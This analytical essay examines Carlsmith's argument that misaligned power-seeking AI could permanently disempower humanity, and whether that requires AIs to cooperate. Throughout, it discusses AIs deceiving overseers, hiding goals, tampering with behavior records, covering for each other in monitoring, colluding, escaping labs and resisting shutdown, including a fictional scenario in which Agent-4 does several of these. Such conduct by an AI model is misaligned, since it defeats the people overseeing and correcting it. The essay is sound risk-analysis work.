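Another commenter on the essay went further, arguing that the threat to think about is humans losing control, whether or not any AI takes it. On this view, competition could favor companies and governments that leave people out of decisions, and AIs would gain a DSA only later, as a result. This could happen even if each AI assistant were controllable, because nobody has a plan for controlling the system they form together. The commenter also wondered whether anyone has such control today. If no one does, the danger might be better described as a failure to gain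 control.

The aggregation step concerns the share of power that humans hold collectively, so it doesn't require any person or group to be in control now. It does require *misaligned* power-seeking. If every AI did what its user asked and humanity still drifted into permanent powerlessness, that disaster would fall outside Carlsmith's fifth premise. Someone who finds it likely should add its probability to the total risk separately, without raising the 40% estimate.

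## Does the aggregation step assume that AIs cooperate?

Carlsmith did not assume in 2021 that AIs cooperate. In a passage on why companies might release risky systems, he wrote that the misbehavior of many "individual (and indeed, uncoordinated) systems can add up to catastrophe". No single system or release has to be the cause. His example is a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which automated systems go wrong one after another during a crisis.

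He states his assumption clearly in that sentence but gives little argument for it. He is discussing incentives at that point, and how the small risks that each company runs accumulate. He claims that uncoordinated failures *can* add up, but he doesn't explain there how AIs that ignore or fight one another would end up with nearly all the power.

Later in the report, Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned AI gain power, and coordination is the tenth. He mainly has in mind copies of one system, which might share information and work together much better than groups of people do. He adds in parentheses that AIs with fairly different objectives might also coordinate against humans, and says this could be a substantial advantage. One AI could use most of the other factors by itself, such as hacking, money, persuasion and control of automated factories. He also describes misaligned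 AIs as competing for power with humans "and with each other".

He says that the safety of different AI systems can be correlated "even without active coordination amongst relevant actors". The actors he means are the developers, not the AIs, so this remark is not about whether the AIs communicate with each other.

### Where the picture of a united side comes from

The chimpanzee analogy can still easily leave readers imagining an AI camp and a human camp, because humans needed cooperation, though not a ruler, to dominate chimpanzees. The people who cleared the chimpanzees' forests shared languages, traded tools and mostly obeyed laws. If every human had worked alone, chimpanzees might have little to worry about. The analogy is therefore weak evidence about a group whose members don't cooperate at all.

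Some readers instead picture a single AI so strong that the question of cooperation doesn't arise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) starts from one misaligned AGI, an AI with very general abilities, and supposes that it could dominate humanity. The paper then cites Carlsmith among researchers who see a high risk that such a system would disempower people.

Thorstad describes the argument as being about multiple agents with "a wide variety of goals" that all have reason to seek power. This is closer to Carlsmith's version, and it assumes little unity among the AIs. If a thousand AIs want power for different purposes, each has a motive to take it from the other AIs as well as from humans.

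### Aschenbrenner's objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2021. He praised it but thought that its general-sounding argument depended on something much more specific. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that the disaster needs either "foom", a sudden leap in ability by one AI, or deception by many AIs that is both long-lasting and correlated. Put in order, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

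1. APS systems will arrive in a world that already has many other capable AIs and several strong militaries.
2. If one of these systems openly seeks power, the rest of the world can usually stop it.
3. An AI could get past these defenses if it suddenly became far more capable than everyone else.
4. Without such a leap, AIs will get enough power only if people gradually hand it over, and people will do that only if the AIs seem harmless for years.
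5. One AI is unlikely to receive all that power, because rival countries won't put the same system, or very similar ones, in charge of all their militaries.
6. People would therefore have to hand power to many different AIs. Those AIs would all have to be misaligned in a very correlated way and would have to "collaborate to collectively deceive us" from the beginning.
7. This is implausible, because the AIs would have many chances to slip up or to betray one another.

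The argument is valid. Anyone who accepts the first five steps and rules out a sudden leap is left with the conspiracy described in the sixth. The argument depends heavily on the second step, though, and whether rivals would keep a power-seeking AI in check is a large, separate question.

A toy calculation shows why the conspiracy looks unlikely. Suppose twenty AIs have to keep a secret for ten years, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of giving it away. The chance that the secret survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. Very capable AIs might keep secrets much better than this, and their failures might not be independent. But if a plot needs every member's silence, each added member makes it more likely to be exposed.

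Aschenbrenner also allowed for a milder outcome, in which people let AIs take over because they don't much mind. His example was an AI that sincerely maximizes economic output, mostly serving human welfare but neglecting opera. He thought most cases where people fail to stop an AI would be of this kind, and he mostly left them out when he halved Carlsmith's probability for the aggregation step. Carlsmith disagreed, replying that in most cases where the first five premises hold, people would have wanted to prevent their loss of power but been unable to.

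### Misaligned, deceptive or working together

In his written replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith separates three things that the sixth step runs together.

| | What it means | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated misalignment | Many AIs are prone to seek power in unintended ways because of a common cause. | Very plausible |
| Correlated deception | Many AIs mislead people about their aims or actions. | He expects a lot of deception if misalignment is common, but no joint scheme from the beginning. |
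| Active collaboration | Misaligned AIs work together, on deception or on anything else. | Possible, but he doesn't assume it. |

Suppose students at thirty schools cheat on an exam. Their motives are correlated if they all care about grades and not the subject because universities look only at grades. Their deception is correlated if they all hide phones up their sleeves. They are collaborating only if they send one another the answers, so proof that no messages passed between the schools would not show that the students were honest.

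For Carlsmith, the common cause is the difficulty of alignment, since all developers would face the same unsolved problem. Even with partial progress, the best systems would still tend to be misaligned if the known methods worked only on weaker systems or carried too high an alignment tax.

His answer about deception is less clear-cut than his other two. He names correlated deception but denies *coordinated* deception. He also thinks that deception follows fairly directly from an AI's reasons for seeking power, at least if the AI cares about the longer term. If so, many misaligned AIs will deceive people at the same time and for the same reason, so their deception will be correlated whether or not they have a joint plan.

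The difference between correlated and coordinated deception matters a great deal in the toy example. The conspiracy, in which all twenty AIs share one secret, has a one in 28,500 chance of lasting ten years. If each AI instead keeps its own secret, with the same 5% chance per year of exposure, people will have caught about eight of them on average after ten years, and about twelve misaligned AIs will still be hidden.

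However, a shared flaw that makes failures more widespread also makes each discovered failure more informative. If eight AIs turn out to be deceptive and the other twelve came from the same training methods, people have good reason to suspect the twelve. Aschenbrenner's point about warning shots therefore still has some force when the AIs aren't conspiring.

The strength of this point depends on how people respond to the warnings. Carlsmith thinks recognizing a problem is a long way from solving it. A developer who penalizes an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable AIs will also be better at predicting which power grabs would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem remains. And some companies may go ahead despite understanding the risk.

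Aschenbrenner hoped that one frightening incident would lead to a moratorium, during which people could use narrower AI tools to work on alignment. Carlsmith agreed that help from earlier and safer systems is one of the main ways things could go well, but he doubted that a moratorium would happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to scare the world into halting a very profitable industry but not capable enough to succeed. He suspected that the range of ability that meets both conditions may be narrow.

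### Power that AIs take without permission

Much of the disagreement is about the fourth step, where people hand over power because the AIs seem harmless. Carlsmith expects AIs to take a lot of the power rather than be given it. One AI might hack its way onto the internet, copy itself, and quietly earn money and improve its abilities. Another might persuade a company to do what it wants. He suspected that Aschenbrenner was assuming people would reverse every power grab short of world takeover. Carlsmith thinks people may never reverse some of these grabs, which may simply join the "background set of many problems" that the world is dealing with.

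An AI that takes power in this way only has to get away with its own theft, without relying on twenty others to keep quiet for ten years. If many AIs do this separately, people lose power without having trusted any of them.

People might also hand over power to AIs despite knowing the risk. Carlsmith returns to his story of the superintelligent chimps, who are so useful that some people employ them while knowing that they would seize power if they could. Some of the chimps might lie, but he isn't sure that disempowerment strictly requires any deception. A company might give an AI it knows is unreliable control of a trading desk because the profits are high and its competitors are doing the same.

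These replies answer the claim that joint deception is necessary, but they do less to show that the alternatives are likely. People can look for servers that an AI has stolen, and an AI whose owners already distrust it will probably work under restrictions. Aschenbrenner could drop the sixth step and still argue that people would catch most of the AIs that steal servers.

Carlsmith is also cautious about how far people could benefit from AIs betraying one another. He thinks it would help if one AI truthfully exposed another's deception, and that people should try to reward AIs for doing so. But he calls this a "temporary fix, if it works at all", and he sees most attempts to restrain misaligned AIs without solving alignment the same way. He says competition among misaligned AIs is useful only if it leaves *humans* able to compete.

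If capabilities rise slowly and several AIs have comparable power, however, he broadly expects complicated bargaining and trade between humans and misaligned AIs that aren't yet extremely powerful, rather than "a single 'AI bloc' united against the humans". He calls this "a source of comfort", but it applies only to AIs that still have something to gain from people. A misaligned AI may be willing to make a deal if it needs electricity, legal permission or protection from a rival, but it has less reason to if it can get these things by itself.

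He doesn't quantify the comfort, and it isn't clear how much of it his 40% already includes. His report, written before the exchange, mentions complicated dynamics of "competition and coordination", but his brief explanation of the 40% mentions neither bargaining among AIs nor the lack of a united AI side.

### Does a conspiracy have to start at the beginning?

Aschenbrenner's phrase "from the beginning" may set too strict a condition, because AIs that work together could start doing so later. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an American AI called Agent-4 expects that its developers may soon shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy then strikes a deal with Deep-1, a misaligned AI that already does most of the work at China's leading lab. The two had no joint plan until Agent-4 was at risk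 of being shut down.

The scenario also includes an AI that exposes another. The US government uses Elara-3, an AI from a rival American company, to test Agent-4 for misalignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has tampered with the records of its own behavior and casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still orders Agent-4's shutdown, but by then Chinese researchers are running it without knowing whose side it is on.

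The scenario is fictional, so it can't show how likely any of this is. The alliance is also easier to imagine because Deep-1 began as a stolen copy of Agent-2, Agent-4's predecessor. The scenario is useful mainly because it separates two assumptions that Aschenbrenner combined. AIs could deceive people separately for years and form an alliance late, when one of them has something to offer. That requires far less luck than twenty AIs keeping a secret from their first day. It is still cooperation, though, so it supports a different route to disempowerment from the one Carlsmith defended.

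### The step without cooperation

The part of the aggregation step about many uncoordinated AIs can be reconstructed from four sub-claims. Carlsmith doesn't list them, but each has a basis in his report or in his replies to Aschenbrenner.

1. Most of the most capable AI systems are misaligned.
2. Humans, with the tools they control, can't compete with those systems.
3. People fail to correct the problem.
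4. The loss of power is permanent.

If all four sub-claims are true, humanity has lost power, and none of them mentions an agreement among AIs. Carlsmith's 40% also covers takeover by a single AI, which could happen even if the first is false.

The sub-claim that **most of the most capable systems are misaligned** depends on how correlated misalignment is across systems, because the earlier premises require only *some* misaligned systems. Even if building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones, three leading labs might do the extra work and succeed while a dozen careless ones fail. The sub-claim therefore also depends on who builds the most capable systems and whether the safe methods still work on them.

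Carlsmith describes two ways people could stay competitive with misaligned APS systems. They could build aligned APS systems to match them, which he thinks would be great if they can manage it. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, good cybersecurity, control over computer chips, existing armies, and misaligned AIs that still do useful work under the right conditions. He regards these advantages as mostly temporary if AI capabilities keep rising. He thinks this, more than anything about AIs cooperating, is the main source of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

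Part of his pessimism rests on an assumption he states openly, that planning and strategic awareness give an AI an advantage at science, strategy, persuasion and other activities that bring power. If simpler tools did these jobs just as well, people could use those tools to keep up with misaligned APS systems. He finds the advantage highly plausible but not guaranteed, and says its absence would be "a big source of comfort".

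This second sub-claim replaces the assumption that AIs cooperate. In Aschenbrenner's argument, the AIs have to stick together because otherwise some of them would fight the others, and humans would come out ahead. But if no side under human control is strong enough to matter, fighting among the AIs doesn't put humans in charge. Similarly, when two empires go to war over a valley, the farmers who live there don't become its rulers, whichever empire wins. The farmers may get better terms from an empire that wants their grain, and Carlsmith concedes roughly the same for humans.

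The sub-claim that "humans can't compete" does not by itself show that humans would lose power, because people often keep power over others who are more capable than they are. The elderly owner of a hotel chain may be worse than her managers at every part of the business, but she can still fire them because courts and banks recognize her as the owner. People who are outclassed lose power only if the more capable party is willing to take over and nobody can stop it, so the conclusion also depends on the other three sub-claims.

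The sub-claim makes an assumption about cooperation among people rather than among AIs. Carlsmith compares misaligned AIs with "realistically-cooperating humans" and their tools. Governments might stay competitive for years if they pooled their armies, chips and best AIs, but might not if they hid their research from one another. A reader who expects human institutions to cooperate in a crisis therefore has reason to lower the probability, even if that reader agrees with Carlsmith about everything concerning the AIs.

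Whether correction fails depends on when people act as well as on who is stronger, while competition depends only on who is stronger. People who would lose a long contest could still win by shutting the AIs down early, while there are few AIs. Or people could have the means to win but fail to use them because governments can't agree that anything is wrong. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI may keep behaving well long after its release because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. Disruption caused by other misaligned AIs could later make it worth the risk.

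The aggregation step assumes that people's loss of power is permanent. Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which people can't fully defeat misaligned AIs but don't lose everything either. For example, an AI might have made so many backup copies that getting rid of it would mean shutting down the internet. People might then agree to leave it some limited domain and keep the rest. If such a deal lasted, the aggregation step would be false. Carlsmith calls this situation "quite dire" and doubts that it would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still want more power and have opportunities to get it. He says he hasn't analyzed these cases in depth, so this is probably the least developed part of the argument.

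### What cooperation would make easier

Cooperation among the AIs would raise the probability of some sub-claims much more than others.

| Sub-claim | How it changes if misaligned AIs cooperate |
|---|---|
| Most top systems are misaligned | Slightly easier to satisfy. AIs that help with research could pass their aims on to new systems or hide one another's flaws. |
| Humans can't compete | Easier. AIs that are individually too weak to outmatch people could pool their abilities. |
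| Correction fails | Much easier. No AI warns people about the others, and they can choose the worst moment to act. |
| The loss is permanent | Easier. People can't regain a share of power by helping one AI against another. |

Cooperation among AIs affects correction the most, because many ways of catching a misaligned AI depend on another AI. If AIs review one another's code, monitor one another's network traffic and grade one another in safety tests, an AI that covers for another defeats the safeguard. Misaligned AIs that don't cooperate might report one another, though they could have their own reasons to stay silent.

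Cooperation can also make up for a lack of ability, so weaker AIs may be enough to endanger people. An AI that writes excellent software but knows little about weapons might be no great threat alone, but much more of one with a partner that knows about weapons. Misaligned AIs that don't cooperate endanger people only if people can't match them even while the AIs obstruct one another. That requires a larger gap in ability between AIs and people, which may take longer to appear and so give people more time to make corrections.

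### Is the charge fair?

Logically, the aggregation step does not require AIs to cooperate. The human share of power can stay near zero even if every misaligned AI fights every other. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that his main concern applies "even if such systems continue to compete amongst one another".

The charge is stronger as a complaint about what the argument leaves unproved. Without cooperation, the step depends on a common cause that makes most of the best systems misaligned and on people being unable to keep up. Carlsmith gives reasons to find both plausible, but does not prove them. Aschenbrenner could fairly say that he was asked to replace one demanding condition, a conspiracy, with another. But research on whether AIs collude bears directly on a conspiracy, while Carlsmith's version depends more on whether safe methods keep up with new capabilities and whether aligned AIs perform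 as well as misaligned ones.

In Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* (2024), Aschenbrenner writes that AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. This leap worried him more than it had in 2021, when he treated it as an exception, but he was still optimistic that people could solve alignment. In his review, "foom" produced one dominant AI, whereas here the leap produces billions of agents. He calls them a "small civilization of superintelligences" and writes that they might "conspire to cut out the humans", so he still pictured AIs acting together.

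The same chapter describes smaller failures, such as an agent committing fraud, a model copying itself out of its lab, an automated researcher falsifying a result, and a drone swarm exceeding its orders. Situational Awareness groups these as "isolated incidents" and contrasts them with larger or more systematic failures, up to a robot rebellion. Carlsmith's aggregation step concerns cases between these, in which the incidents are not part of a plan but are too numerous for people to undo.

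A reader who skips that ground can easily give the step too high a probability. If each of the four sub-claims has a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, the route has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the reader instead pictures the AIs as one side and therefore assumes that correction fails, that sub-claim rises to 100% and the product rises to about 51%. The extra ten points come from an alliance that Carlsmith did not assume. The effect could be larger, because a united side would also make it harder for humans to compete and easier for AIs to keep what they took.

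A reader may also make the opposite error and put the step at 5% because a grand conspiracy seems absurd, even though that is only one of the ways the step could come true. Both readers could check their estimates by imagining that every misaligned AI would betray any other for a little more computing power. If an estimate changes a lot, it depended on whether the AIs cooperate, and the reader has to decide separately how likely that is.

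## Do other versions of the argument assume one AI, a united group or many rivals?

Several writers have restated Carlsmith's argument or built similar ones, and they word the premise about disempowerment differently. The premise could often be true even if the misaligned AIs were rivals, each seeking power for itself. This includes some versions where the author's supporting reasons apply only to a single AI or a united group.

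### Short wordings that leave room for rivals

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* words the premise as "This misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment". It omits Carlsmith's "in aggregate", but the previous premise is about *some* misaligned systems seeking power, so "this" can refer to power-seeking by many rival AIs or by just one.

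Hadshar doesn't compare these cases, because the review covers the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking but not the step from there to disempowerment. In a footnote, Hadshar mentions multi-agent interactions as a third pathway to existential catastrophe, separate from misuse and loss of control. Rival power-seeking AIs seem to fit both the multi-agent and loss-of-control pathways, so someone who estimates the risk from each pathway separately could easily count them twice or leave them out of both.

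Carlsmith dropped the phrase too when he cut his report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the moral importance of the long-term future. Thorstad, one of the book's editors, takes his own list of premises directly from that chapter, including "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity". This problem is that some misaligned systems seek power over people, so the premise can still be true if those systems are rivals. Carlsmith quoted the chapter's conclusion in his 2023 announcement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, and it also refers to multiple systems. He puts the risk above 10% and describes humans losing power to "AI systems we've lost control over".

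The missing words matter more in Thorstad's criticism of the argument than in his restatement of it. He objects that the argument needs AI agents that would pursue power "to a degree that, if successful," would permanently disempower humanity. This could mean each agent's success or their combined success. The claim is very demanding if each agent has to want enough power to disempower humanity by itself, but if their combined success is enough, each can want much less power and none has to want to rule.

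Thorstad could reply that an AI with ordinary scruples wouldn't steal even a small share. That is a good reply to cases of outright theft, but a weaker one if each AI does something that looks nearly harmless, such as quietly keeping a few servers its operators have forgotten about, and only the combined effect is harmful.

### When "AI" could mean one system or all of them

The philosopher Leonard Dung built an argument of his own, with a deadline of 2100. In outline, Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, reasons as follows:

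1. People will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, misaligned AI of this kind will exist.
4. Such misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

"AI" is a mass noun here, like "traffic", so it can refer to any number of things. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse if heavy enough traffic drives onto it. The traffic could be one overloaded truck or two hundred cars. The cars would all have to be on the bridge at once to make it collapse, but their drivers wouldn't have to agree on anything.

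The drivers in the bridge example aren't trying to collapse it. If the engineer's warning included a step about drivers trying to do so, it would cover one saboteur or a convoy of them but miss an ordinary traffic jam. Dung's fourth premise, which requires AI to try to disempower humanity, similarly misses rival AIs that each want a few data centers for their own purposes. Together, they could leave people with almost nothing without any of them trying to disempower humanity. The premise would then be false and the argument would fail, even though its conclusion had come true.

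It is unclear how often this would happen. Carlsmith said in 2024 that AIs in a takeover scenario may at first seek only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, but he expects that at some point they would aim directly at takeover.

Dung also uses "capable" in a strict sense: an AI is capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed when it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen would beat Dung at chess. For a single AI, this makes the last premise true almost by definition. The definition is harder to apply to rivals. If two AIs could each take over unopposed but would thwart each other's attempts, neither is capable in this sense while the other is around. Dung supports the claim about capability partly by noting that AIs could multiply quickly and coordinate seamlessly, which suggests that he pictures the copies on the same side.

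A critic pressed this point in an online discussion of Dung's paper. By the time small groups can build very capable AI, the critic argued, the world will be full of AIs with a stake in preventing a takeover. Owning a gun doesn't make anyone very powerful if everybody else can own one too. The critic added that one can easily pick out a group of people who together hold over 99% of the world's wealth. They could in principle conquer everyone else but don't, largely because they aren't coordinated. The systems grouped together as "AI" may likewise have no common plan.

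Someone replying as the paper's author conceded part of this. They said a unified agent with enough power and no concern for people would plausibly try to take control, but the outcome is "hard to predict" if the AIs don't coordinate or aren't fully misaligned. That is a large concession, since the five premises never mention coordination.

The same critic thinks humans will more or less by default end up with less than 1% of world income, and finds this acceptable if they live well. According to the reply, the paper is about worse outcomes, mainly extinction or perpetual oppression. The critic's comfortable future might still satisfy Carlsmith's premise if income brings power and misaligned power-seeking caused the shift. The critic's point about rivals therefore counts against a violent takeover much more than against the aggregation step.

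Arguments that aren't set out step by step also shift between one AI and many. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that if we race China to build advanced AI, humans could lose their future to "agents far more intelligent than we are". A few pages later they describe only one such agent, writing that if artificial superintelligence escapes human control, "it might itself become the hierarch", meaning the single authority above all states. But if each superpower lost control of its own superintelligence, humans could lose their future to two agents without either becoming the hierarch. This distinction hardly affects the advice to avoid a race, but it would affect a probability estimate.

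### Cooperation as an open assumption

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, avoided the ambiguity in 2022 by asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He then asked who would win, and left the AIs' motives for later essays. He defined winning as the AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which requires more than leaving humans with a small share of power.

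His case doesn't need AIs that are cleverer than people. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run a copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or roughly 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion, and Karnofsky expected the number to grow quickly as the AIs earned money and rented more hardware.

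Adding up the copies makes sense because Karnofsky put them all on one side. To the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance one another, he answered that if the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans. If the 300 million copies were instead split into ten equal, hostile groups, each would have 30 million members and nine enemies besides humanity, so the total would no longer measure any group's strength. Humans might still lose, but that wouldn't follow from Karnofsky's comparison.

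He at least makes the assumption easy to find and remove. When a commenter asked why AIs should be expected to coordinate, the reply was that the question was outside the essay's scope.

An army of copies is also one of three routes to disempowerment in 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, the 2026 version of a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its claim is that power-seeking AI systems "could successfully disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe". The plural leaves room for rivals, but the three routes don't:

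- A single superintelligent AI develops extraordinary abilities.
- A massive number of copies of a roughly human-level AI coordinate.
- Different advanced AIs decide to unite against humanity.

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed version of the story about copies. In it, an AI hides its power-seeking goals, companies copy it perhaps hundreds of millions of times, and the copies behave well until they have an overwhelming advantage. The story assumes that identical copies want the same outcome, which would be false if each copy's goal were to keep *itself* running.

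The 80,000 Hours guide considers rivalry between AIs only in the period after humans have lost. It suggests that the AIs might then compete for resources, or that one might seize control over the others. 80,000 Hours covers gradual disempowerment in a separate article, as a related but distinct threat. The guide therefore gives readers little help in judging whether rival AIs could cause humans to lose.

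A probability for the claim that AIs "could" disempower humanity also can't replace Carlsmith's 40%, because someone can be nearly certain that AIs could do this and still think it unlikely that they will.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) distinguish the cases more clearly. One reason AIs might gain power is "supercapability", being extremely good at tasks that bring power. Another is "supernumerosity", the sheer number of copies. "If these systems cooperated", they write, their numbers might let them seize substantial collective power.

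Their remaining reason has no such condition. People might hand power to AIs because the AIs are useful, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. Rival AIs can gain power this way as easily as allied ones. If two enemy armies both give misaligned AIs control of their drones, the generals on both sides may lose control while the AIs go on fighting each other. Bales and colleagues don't trace how this case could lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but their list of reasons covers the case.

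### How much the classic arguments depend on a single AI

In 2024, Carlsmith critically examined what he considers the classic argument for AI takeover, which he finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and much of Yudkowsky's writing. The argument typically concerns a single superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that cases in which an AI needs to coordinate with other AIs to take over have received "significantly less attention", and he counted this among the argument's important weak points.

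The gap matters because the classic argument relies heavily on takeover being easy. If success is almost certain, the AI has no reason to fear failure. If it can choose among many methods, it can probably find one that doesn't violate any prohibition it has learned, such as a rule against killing. If it gives up almost nothing by taking over, even a tiny benefit is reason enough. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so.

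Takeover looks less attractive to an AI that needs partners with different goals, because it has to share the result. Suppose an AI values ruling alone at 100, continuing its ordinary work at 20 and a failed attempt at 0. With a 95% chance of ruling alone, an attempt is worth 95 to it, far more than continuing its work. Now suppose it needs nine equal partners and values power in proportion to its share. Even certain success is then worth only 10, so it does better to continue its work. Other numbers would give other answers, but an argument about one AI can't be assumed to hold for ten.

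Bostrom's book mostly fits Carlsmith's description. 80,000 Hours says it has the most extensive discussion of the route through a single superintelligence, and Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in terms of one agent's lead. He also gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, or worlds with many AIs, but it is largely about wages, population growth and whether a single dominant power would form later, and much less about how several AIs might take power from humans.

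Groups of AIs now get more attention. For example, two of the three routes 80,000 Hours describes involve them. Groups that never unite still get little attention. An exception is Bales, who compares them to a plague of locusts, though as an illustration rather than a step in a probability estimate.

### The wordings side by side

| Version | Key wording | Case assumed | Could it be true of rivals? | Probability attached? |
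|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | "will lead to permanent human disempowerment" | Left open | Yes | No |
| Carlsmith, 2025 chapter | "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity" | Several systems, with their relations left open | Yes | Above 10% for the whole argument |
| Thorstad | Same as Carlsmith's chapter | Left open in the premise | Yes | No |
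| Dung | "such AI will try to disempower humanity" | One AI, or many acting as one | Only if at least one tries to disempower humanity | No, but he invites readers to supply their own |
| Karnofsky | "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity" | A united group | No | No |
| 80,000 Hours | "could successfully disempower humanity" | One AI, coordinating copies or colluding AIs | Yes, but none of the three routes involves rivals | None of its own |
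| Bales and colleagues | "If these systems cooperated" | One AI, a cooperating group, or AIs to which people hand power | Yes, if people hand over the power | No |

Readers who make their own estimates can't safely reuse a number from one version of the argument in another. The last premise of Dung's argument should get close to 100%, because "capable" already means that an attempt would succeed. Doubts about whether people could stop the AI belong in his earlier premises. In Carlsmith's 2021 argument, those doubts are a main reason the fifth premise gets only 40%. Replacing that 40% with the 100% from Dung's last premise would raise Carlsmith's total from about 5% to nearly 13%, with no new evidence about AI.

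## Would misaligned AIs cooperate against humans?

Karnofsky asked readers to assume that AIs would band together against people, and two of the three routes that 80,000 Hours describes depend on such an alliance. In an appendix to his 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists what anyone predicting this alliance has to explain. The AIs in it must all be misaligned, they must be able to coordinate, and coordinating must be in their interests. They must also prefer this alliance to the others open to them, such as a lasting partnership with a group of humans who keep a real share of power.

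He compares this with robbing a man called Bob. A large enough group of people, or of psychopaths, could take everything Bob owns. Law and conscience help stop them, but the theft would also be a nuisance to organize, each thief would get very little, and nobody has a particular reason to single out Bob. Humanity is a more tempting target, since it owns nearly everything and can switch the AIs off.

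### Could AIs trust one another?

Copies of a single model have the best prospects for cooperating. They probably share long-term goals, and one copy can use another's notes without much explanation. Selfish copies would be rivals, but Carlsmith leaves open whether AIs would come to see themselves this way. A selfish copy that runs for only an afternoon would gain little from world power, so this rivalry matters mostly among long-lived copies.

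AIs from different companies need some other reason to believe each other's promises. The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses several. One is that if there is a best way to draw conclusions from evidence, very capable AIs will all move toward it, so each can predict the others by examining its own thinking. Two old friends might likewise invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. An AI that knows its choice will match the others' only has to compare the outcome where all keep the bargain with the outcome where all cheat, and it can pick the better one without sending a message.

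But similar skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee matching choices. Two chess grandmasters can often guess each other's next move, yet each still tries to win. The argument requires the AIs' decisions to be so closely linked that none can cheat while the others cooperate. *A Common-Sense Case* answers that an AI tempted to cheat would realize that equally good reasoners had thought of it too, in which case none could trust the others and all would lose. That may hold for AIs that think identically, but it is less convincing for an AI that is slightly ahead of the others or knows something they don't.

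AIs might also be able to make binding agreements with each other. They could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, give it all their resources and let it prevent conflict between them. Humans couldn't join on equal terms, because they still wouldn't know how to specify their values for a machine and so couldn't check whether the successor had them.

But the AIs couldn't build this successor while people were still in charge, as *A Common-Sense Case* concedes, and any of them might try to sabotage it in its own favor. They would therefore have to trust one another throughout the takeover, before they had the successor that would make them trustworthy. They would also have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. Today's AIs consist of huge arrays of numbers with no readable list of goals, so two AIs might learn as little about each other's goals by exchanging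 code as two people would by exchanging brain scans.

Ownership also makes it harder for AIs to cooperate, because companies guard their models from competitors. A rival's AI normally can't examine a company's model, while the company can examine it with every tool it has. Any method that lets one AI verify another's intentions would probably also help people verify them. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would form alliances while they are only a little more capable than their overseers. The reason is weaker for more capable AIs, which might understand evidence that people can't, or invent a verification method and keep it secret.

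The main argument of *A Common-Sense Case* is that AIs might cooperate against humans because they can talk to each other far more often than humans can talk to them. In an analogy, two industrial nations want to colonize a pre-industrial tribe's land. The nations are old enemies and have nothing in particular against the tribe, so a member of the tribe offers to help one of them cheat the other. But he sees their diplomats only occasionally, while the diplomats meet each other constantly. Between his visits, both nations learn of his plan, and the one he meant to cheat makes the other a better offer. They split the land, even though they have never liked each other. AIs that can exchange thousands of messages while a human drafts one might reach a similar deal.

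Rivals have many times in history divided a weaker party's property among themselves. The story assumes that the diplomats can meet freely, whereas an AI's developer may be able to prevent or monitor its contacts with other AIs. Most AIs also still communicate largely in words that people can read. But reading the messages afterwards is much less useful than taking part in the conversation if the AIs have already made a deal and acted on it.

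### Would they side with each other or with people?

AIs with different goals may still share an interest in weakening human control. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both get more done if people couldn't shut them down, retrain them or ration their computing power. They could make a deal to resist that control, just as companies that sell different products can lobby together against the same tax.

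But those human limits also restrain each AI's rivals. If the theorem AI is much stronger, courts, power companies and security teams may be all that keeps it from taking the paperclip AI's computers. A weak AI might therefore want people to stay in charge, but only as long as they could protect it. If it expected people to lose anyway, it would have a reason to join the winning side early.

In the first comment on *A Common-Sense Case*, a critic argues that partly aligned AIs would naturally side with humanity because they share some concern for people, and that misaligned AIs would form a coalition against both out of necessity. The critic compares the misaligned AIs to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which fought on the same side but would almost certainly have turned on each other after a victory. This is plausible if enough of the strongest AIs are partly aligned. It is much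 less reassuring if most of them are misaligned, which is the case the aggregation step is mainly about.

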